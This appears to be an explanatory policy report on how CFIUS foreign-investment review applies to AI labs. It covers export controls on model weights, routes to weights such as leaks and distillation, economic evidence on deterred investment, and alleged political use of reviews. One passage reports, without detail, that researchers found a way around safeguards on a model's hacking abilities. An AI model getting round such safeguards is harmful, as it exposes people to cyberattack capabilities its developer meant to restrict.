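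The case for allowing passive foreign investment is stronger on access to model weights than on influence over the lab. CFIUS's conditions can keep an investor out of meetings, but they can't stop executives from wanting to please it. Blocking the share purchase would remove only some of this influence, though. Abu Dhabi is also building a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners, including OpenAI, and a government that supplies a lab's electricity has leverage over the lab even if it owns no shares.

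### Whether model weights are a critical technology

For technical access, much depends on whether export controls cover a lab's models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls, used its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to create the first control entry for model weights. The entry, 4E091, covers closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations).

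Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported that on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

Commerce appears never to have completed its rescission of the framework. The government's 2025 regulatory agenda listed a plan to rescind it, but on June 30, 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as one the administration had a policy of not enforcing.

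The CFIUS definition of critical technology depends on what the Commerce Control List includes, whether or not Commerce enforces it. If 4E091 remains on the list as a regional stability control, a lab with a large closed model makes a critical technology. A Gulf fund taking 3 percent and an observer seat might then have to file. Treasury would be in an awkward position if it punished a fund for ignoring a control that Commerce tells its own staff to ignore, but a cautious investor would file.

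On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. According to HSF Kramer, a law firm, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone.

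The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners and to foreign employees, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. A legal technology company with staff in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The legal basis of a letter like this determines whether it makes a model a critical technology under CFIUS rules. Commerce relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The CFIUS definition includes such technologies when Commerce controls them under the same section of the law, so on a plain reading the models qualified while the letter was in force. The definition does not cover controls based on Commerce's other ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

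The plain reading of the letter is open to doubt. Mayer Brown called it novel for Commerce to treat a model itself as a controlled item, and a private letter to one company is a strange way to classify a technology. Even if the reading is right, the letter stopped mattering for new investments once Commerce withdrew it. A published entry for dangerous models, which Mayer Brown suggests as one option, would be much clearer for investors and labs.

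### Routes to the weights that need no investment

A CFIUS review can keep model weights from a foreign investor. It can lead to a ban on buying a whole lab, or to conditions on a smaller stake, such as requiring the investor to stay out of the lab's offices and computer networks.

A foreign company can get a lab's model without buying the lab. In an example that CustomsMobile reprints, a foreign company buys only a piece of proprietary software from an American company. CFIUS cannot review the purchase because software alone is not a business, but it could if the buyer also acquired the customer lists, trademarks and domain names. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a copy of a model's weights. A license to use American technology abroad is not a covered control transaction either. Only export controls that cover the model could stop these deals.

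A thief also doesn't need shares in a lab to steal its model weights. Massey recounts that Meta's LLaMA 1 model leaked onto the message board 4chan soon after its release in February 2023. A spy agency could break into a lab's servers or bribe an engineer. Blocking a Gulf fund's purchase of shares wouldn't prevent either kind of theft, unless the fund's position would have made the theft easier. A seat at board meetings where directors discuss security weaknesses might do that, so CFIUS can fairly ask about it.

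Foreign rivals can also hire a lab's engineers, who bring knowledge with them, if not the weights. Export controls partly address this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. The June letter applied this rule to Anthropic's workforce. Applying it broadly would be highly disruptive, since foreign nationals make up 72 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences, according to a figure Massey cites.

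Distillation requires even less access. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Its model may then imitate some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone copying the weights. The developer is only a customer, so there is no investment for CFIUS to review. Export law has not clearly covered this route either. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and the June letter departed from that view. A clear rule on remote access, along with labs' checks on suspicious customers, would do more against distillation than any review of shareholders.

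### Investment, export and emergency powers compared

Massey compares CFIUS with two other powers that the government can use against foreign access to AI models.

| | CFIUS | Export controls | Emergency powers (IEEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government needs | A covered transaction | A controlled item, use or recipient | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" |
| How it acts | Case by case | Mostly through lists and licenses | Through orders and regulations |
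| Example in AI | Forced sale of the Aramco fund's shares | A 2020 license requirement for certain software that analyzes geospatial images | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI |

Massey's main finding is that none of the three stops a foreign adversary from downloading a model that its developer has published. Huawei is on a US export blacklist, but it could download an open model from Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, without investing or signing anything. Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, kept using American open-source tools after Commerce blacklisted it in 2021. The 2025 entry for weights didn't change this because it excluded open models.

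Massey thinks CFIUS does its job well, but wants Congress to let it review new facilities in emerging technologies. Part of Massey's argument rests on the mistaken claim that CFIUS cannot review any foreign transaction in an American AI start-up. CFIUS can already review a deal that gives a foreigner control of one.

Massey's proposal for export controls is more useful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with technical expertise, would draw up a list of emerging and foundational technologies for Commerce to publish. CFIUS's definition would cover any technology Commerce controlled as a result, so labs and investors would know in advance which stakes they had to file.

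For open models, Massey proposes a new agency and a committee that would weigh each powerful model's dangers against the benefits of publishing it and decide how open the model may be. The committee would borrow CFIUS's method of assessing risk but judge the model rather than the investor, so it could act when an entirely American-owned lab planned to publish dangerous weights. But it would restrict open publication, which Massey acknowledges helped the United States take the lead in AI, and American developers might turn to Chinese open models instead.

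## Deterred investment, political use and proposals to narrow review

The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the transactions it reviewed over five years. That rate doesn't resolve two complaints from critics. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, argue that the prospect of a review drives away harmless investors before they file. Members of both parties in Congress argue that presidents use reviews for political ends.

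### How a review can stop a harmless deal

Suppose a Japanese fund wants to invest $4 million in an American robotics startup with four months of cash left, and to take a board observer seat. The startup's lawyers must first work out whether it makes a critical technology, which can mean checking its products against hundreds of pages of export control specifications. If the parties file a declaration, CFIUS may still ask for a full notice, as it did for about a quarter of declarations in 2025, according to the website Legis1. The declaration and notice together can take four months, and by then the startup may have accepted a lower offer from an American fund.

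Legal fees also matter more in a small deal, because a sum that would be negligible in a $10 billion takeover could use up a meaningful part of the $4 million.

Venture firms have a further problem because they invest money from outside investors, known as limited partners. Kupor (2018), then chair of the National Venture Capital Association, told the Senate Banking Committee that some limited partners are foreign. CFIUS examines the rights that limited partners hold, so a wealthy family that values its privacy may avoid funds that back sensitive startups, even if it has nothing to hide.

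The rules created uncertainty, especially at first. Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* (2019) reported that the industry's trade association had asked Treasury to clarify or change 11 areas of the new law, including how to tell whether a firm with overseas offices counts as American. The regulations now define a company's principal place of business, but many other judgments still depend on the facts of a deal.

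Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, but the paper cites no source for that figure. CFIUS reviews 300 to 500 of them and intervenes in a few dozen, well under 1 percent of the total. Heifetz practices at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises companies on CFIUS cases, and Grotto is at Stanford and used to work at the National Security Council. They consulted dozens of other CFIUS lawyers, whose clients would gain from lighter review, though the lawyers themselves might lose some fees if the rules became simpler.

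Critics think the largest cost of CFIUS review probably comes from deals that never reach the committee. The parties to thousands of deals a year pay lawyers to decide whether to file. Many foreign investors also keep their stakes below 10 percent to avoid a review, which leaves startups with less money.

Heifetz and Grotto also object to a 2023 change that CFIUS made through an answer on its website. Startups used to take a foreign investor's money at once and grant a board seat after CFIUS cleared the deal. Now, if the deal requires a filing, the parties must file 30 days before the investor gets any shares. Heifetz and Grotto see no security benefit, since the investor would have stayed passive until clearance. But a startup that has already spent the money may find it hard to refuse the investor's other requests, so the change may have some security benefit.

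### Evidence since the 2018 reform

The best evidence on American startups comes from a 2025 study by the economist Fiona Paine, summarized in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025). Paine compared industries affected by FIRRMA with unaffected ones, before and after the reform. Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer startups in the affected industries, relative to the others. The total number of startups receiving venture funding fell by 10 percent.

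The second number is surprising because Chinese investors had joined only about 10 percent of funding rounds in these industries, so losing 39 percent of those rounds would explain a drop of roughly 4 percent. Much of the remaining decline seems to come from American investors. Venture firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in US startups by about 29 percent relative to their investment abroad. Startups with Chinese backers also had more trouble raising their next round.

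Paine's method controls for anything that affected all industries equally, such as a general worsening of relations with China. It can't fully separate the effect of CFIUS from that of other policies aimed at the same technologies, such as the new export control law Congress passed in the same year as FIRRMA. A fund that moved its money from an affected industry to an unaffected one would also widen the measured gap without investing any less.

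Allied investors may have reacted differently. *Selective Scrutiny*, which tracked foreign acquisitions of technology companies from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their American purchases after FIRRMA, while companies from close US intelligence allies did not. That fits the law's purpose, but it is weak evidence about venture capital, because a company that can afford a takeover can also afford the lawyers needed for a CFIUS review.

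*Shielding or Stifling* (2025) examined deals that CFIUS blocked from 2008 to 2017. After news of the first blocked deal in a sector, entrepreneurial firms there produced about 18 percent fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted around three years. A plausible reason is that founders expected fewer foreign buyers for their companies. This evidence is less direct because the cases all predate the reform and a prohibition is a much bigger shock than a filing requirement.

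*Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) compares screened and unscreened sectors across European countries and over time, from 2007 to 2022. It estimates that screened sectors, which had about 7,200 cross-border venture deals, would have had 2,000 more without screening. European governments blocked very few deals, so most of the loss must have come from investors who gave up or never tried. The estimate can't show how many of those investors were dangerous, and European rules differ from CFIUS's.

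The security benefit of screening is even harder to measure, but there is evidence that foreign investors do learn from startups. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020), as described by Paine and colleagues, examined foreign corporations' investments in US startups from 1976 to 2015. After such an investment, companies in the investor's home country filed more patents in the startup's field. For Chinese investors, the effect was two to three times larger than average. Whether this justifies tighter limits depends on how much the lost technology is assumed to harm US security. In the economists' model, raising barriers is the better policy if the harm is equivalent to 2.3 percent of GDP, but lowering them is better if the harm is much smaller.

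Kateeva, an American maker of equipment for printing display screens, illustrates the difficulty of deciding whether to block a foreign investment. American venture firms had lost interest in funding its expensive growth. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. Its founders and senior engineers later began to leave, and its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to shift to China. Blocking the investment might have kept the technology in the United States, or it might have bankrupted the company sooner.

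The main lesson for AI is to avoid a broad definition. Nearly every software startup now uses AI, so a new rule for "AI companies" would lead thousands of them to consult lawyers. A threshold based on training compute, like the one in the 2025 export control entry for model weights, would limit the cost to a few labs that can easily afford it.

### Proposals to make review cheaper

Heifetz and Grotto make nine proposals, none of which needs an act of Congress. These are the main ones.

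| Problem | Proposal | New regulation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Parties can't tell whether CFIUS has jurisdiction | Publish CFIUS's own jurisdiction analyses without names | No |
| Ordinary encryption software can trigger a mandatory filing | Remove it from the trigger | Yes |
| Few investors qualify for the exemption for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Relax the ownership and board tests | Yes |
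| CFIUS asks repetitive questions | Appoint an "Efficiency Advocate" inside Treasury | No |
| Conditions can be unnecessary or last too long | Have deputy secretaries certify them, with a default limit of five years | No |

The encryption proposal looks like the easiest improvement. A startup can fall under the rule merely because its product uses encryption from a supplier such as Amazon Web Services, and the lawyers Heifetz and Grotto consulted agreed that this does not improve security. Publishing jurisdiction analyses would help AI companies in particular, because the regulations include no example involving a half-built data center or a copy of a model's weights.

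Heifetz and Grotto also endorse the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS would collect information from frequent investors before they file. Treasury announced the program in May 2025, then tested it with a sample of investors and asked for public comments by March 18, 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program* said a final notice was likely later that year, but Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reported in September that the program would probably start in 2027.

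Under Treasury's draft criteria, an investor must have brought at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to bring another within 12 months. Having a single director who is a citizen of an adversary country would disqualify an investor, as would knowingly using equipment from a company on certain US blacklists. Investors that qualify would get no promise of approval, and Pillsbury notes that they would have to supply far more information than an ordinary filing requires.

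The program would therefore do little for the startup in the earlier example. A Japanese fund that makes one sensitive American investment every few years would not qualify. A large state-backed fund that files often might qualify, but CFIUS would still have to examine each stake the fund took in a frontier lab.

### Calls to focus on China

In March 2026, some commenters asked Treasury for a tougher CFIUS. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) that CFIUS wastes resources on low-risk deals because the statute treats all countries alike. ITIF wants a "white list" of approved nations, and a new law that covers Chinese venture investments as well as acquisitions.

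Much of the gap ITIF describes closed in 2018, when FIRRMA extended reviews to some minority stakes. The only stakes still outside review are passive ones, and non-controlling minority stakes in companies that are not TID U.S. businesses. ITIF may be right that many Chinese venture investors avoid scrutiny in practice, but CFIUS would then need more investigators, because it already has the powers a new law would give it. The exemption for investors from four allied countries also already serves as a small white list.

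Swift and Soh (2026), writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argue in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* that Treasury is solving the wrong problem and that the main danger is hidden ownership. They say honest investors will volunteer for the program, while an adversary can set up an American shell company in minutes. They cite the Chinese group Fosun's 2015 purchase of Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI officials. CFIUS examined the purchase only after Fosun had access to the insurer's records.

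A Delaware company under foreign control is still a foreign person in CFIUS law, so Swift and Soh overstate the problem when they say that an American shell company lets an adversary bypass CFIUS entirely. They describe how Canyon Bridge, a Delaware-registered fund with Chinese government money, tried to buy the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. The parties eventually filed, and President Trump blocked the deal in 2017. The difficulty is finding out who controls the shell. Swift and Soh want full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to disclose their real owners, because a Treasury rule exempts more than 99 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover.

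A register of owners would help CFIUS with AI deals without giving it new jurisdiction. It could reveal a hidden Chinese stake in a data center developer, and Commerce could use it to identify who is renting chips.

### Decisions on grounds other than security

Here, a decision is political if officials make it on grounds other than national security. The President's involvement does not make a decision political, because the statute gives the President the final decision. Pleasing voters does not make it political either.

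By this test, U.S. Steel is the most troubling case. Nippon Steel of Japan announced its purchase of the company in December 2023. On March 14, 2024, President Biden publicly opposed the deal, saying "I told our steel workers I have their backs, and I meant it." The companies' court challenge, *Petition for Review* (2025), alleged that he did so before CFIUS's review had begun. CFIUS referred the deal to Biden in December 2024, and he prohibited it in January 2025.

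The companies had an interest in making the order look political, but Biden's statement is on the public record. It suggests that he reached his conclusion before anyone had done the analysis. It doesn't prove that he had no security reasons, since a country may have good ones for keeping its steel mills running.

President Trump had opposed the purchase too, but he let it proceed in June 2025. Nippon agreed to invest $11 billion, maintain American production capacity and give the government a "golden share", which carries special powers but no profits. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* described this as apparently the first time CFIUS had required a perpetual share of this kind. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Biden's power grab hands Trump a steel company* accused both presidents of using security as a pretext for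 industrial policy. An Atlantic Council analysis likewise argued that CFIUS was never meant to manage the competitiveness of American industries. But a ban on closing plants protects both wartime supply and jobs in Pennsylvania, so we can't infer the motive from that condition alone.

The TikTok case is weaker evidence about CFIUS itself, because Trump's 2020 order against the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, went unenforced and Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale. At the July 2025 hearing, according to the House Financial Services Committee transcript, Representative Joyce Beatty, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of using TikTok and U.S. Steel as leverage in unrelated trade talks. If he traded away a security measure for a tariff concession, that would meet the definition of a political decision. Warren Davidson, the Republican chairman, suggested the reverse,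 using tariffs to get a security problem fixed, which would still be a decision on security grounds.

Senators have also asked for reviews of Gulf money in Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery and in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company tied to the Trump family. Senators can ask for a review without prejudging it, even if they dislike the people involved. Paine and colleagues mention that US government reports treat foreign control of media as a credible risk. But if the Gulf funds took only passive stakes in the Paramount deal, CFIUS would have no power over those stakes.

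World Liberty Financial poses a conflict of interest that no rule about jurisdiction can fix, because officials who serve under the President would have to investigate a business that benefits his family. Beatty complained at the hearing that an Abu Dhabi firm was using the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, and called this exactly the kind of transaction CFIUS exists for. It probably isn't, because paying with a company's currency gives the payer no shares in that company. A Gulf stake in World Liberty Financial itself is a better candidate for review. But if CFIUS declined to act, outsiders could not tell whether it had made a sound legal judgment or done a favor.

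At the January 2026 hearing, members again raised Nippon Steel and TikTok. Debevoise & Plimpton reported that members disagreed sharply over which administration had politicized CFIUS but agreed that its credibility depends on nonpartisan security judgments.

### A golden share in an AI lab

The U.S. Steel agreement suggests what a president could demand from an AI company. If a foreign fund sought a board seat at a frontier lab, the government could ask for a golden share with a veto over model releases or over the lab's limits on military use. Such a condition is supposed to address a risk that the investment creates, but a lab short of money might accept one that does not.

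A company such as Anthropic, which has already clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, faces a real risk that reviews could be used for political pressure. For now, a lab can avoid this pressure by offering foreign investors only passive shares. If Congress extended reviews to those shares, labs would lose that option and the President would have a say in nearly every large funding round that includes foreign money.

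Companies could also exploit wider CFIUS powers. Paine and colleagues warn that industries may invoke national security to shield themselves from foreign competitors. An American data center developer would gain if CFIUS delayed a Saudi rival's project, regardless of the security risk.

### Secrecy, courts and reform

Claims of political bias in CFIUS reviews are hard to test because the committee does not disclose individual cases or explain its decisions. To study what draws its attention in *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions*, Li had to assemble 700 cases from company reports, news stories and law firms' briefs. Li found that American companies that controlled key technologies were 48 percent more likely than others to be involved in a CFIUS case. Lightly regulated companies were 8 percent more likely to face review than companies with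 average regulation, and Li argues that governments use reviews to gain influence over them. But companies file most notices voluntarily, so the pattern may partly reflect how cautious their lawyers are.

Courts cannot review the President's security findings, so they offer companies little help. Nippon and U.S. Steel instead challenged the process, arguing that the President may act only after a genuine investigation. Trump's approval of the deal removed their reason to continue the case. Litigation over presidential orders is rare. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued in February 2026 to make the Chinese company Suirui sell Jupiter Systems, and called it the first such enforcement case in a federal district court.

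People who deal with CFIUS may also hesitate to criticize it. When Beatty asked the July 2025 witnesses about Trump's handling of prominent cases, only Sarah Bauerle Danzman, the one academic on the panel, answered. She said, "national security is not a bargaining chip in any trade negotiation." The other witnesses, a lobbyist and two lawyers, may have stayed silent simply to avoid a partisan argument.

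Brian Reissaus, the former CFIUS official, defended confidentiality at that hearing, saying it encourages companies to be open with the government and protects the analysis from politics. Bauerle Danzman agreed that any day a transaction makes the news is "a bad day for CFIUS". The U.S. Steel deal supports their point, since the pressure on it was public from the start. Officials also need some discretion, because a fixed rule can't anticipate every investor's ties or every startup's technology.

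CFIUS's confidentiality protects officials from outside pressure but also hides any pressure from inside the government. Heifetz and Grotto report a consensus among CFIUS lawyers that officials increasingly impose conditions to protect themselves from criticism, especially when an investor has even a remote link to China. Nobody outside CFIUS can check this claim, although the law requires the committee to report to Congress.

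Their proposal that deputy secretaries certify each set of conditions might discourage needless conditions. But deputy secretaries are political appointees, so it could also give the White House more influence over ordinary cases. Publishing anonymized analyses carries less risk of political influence, and Treasury is already considering whether to tell the public more about the risks it finds. Anonymity would be difficult with AI because there are so few frontier labs that readers could often guess which one a case concerned. CFIUS could delay publication or combine several cases and still show whether it treats similar investors alike.
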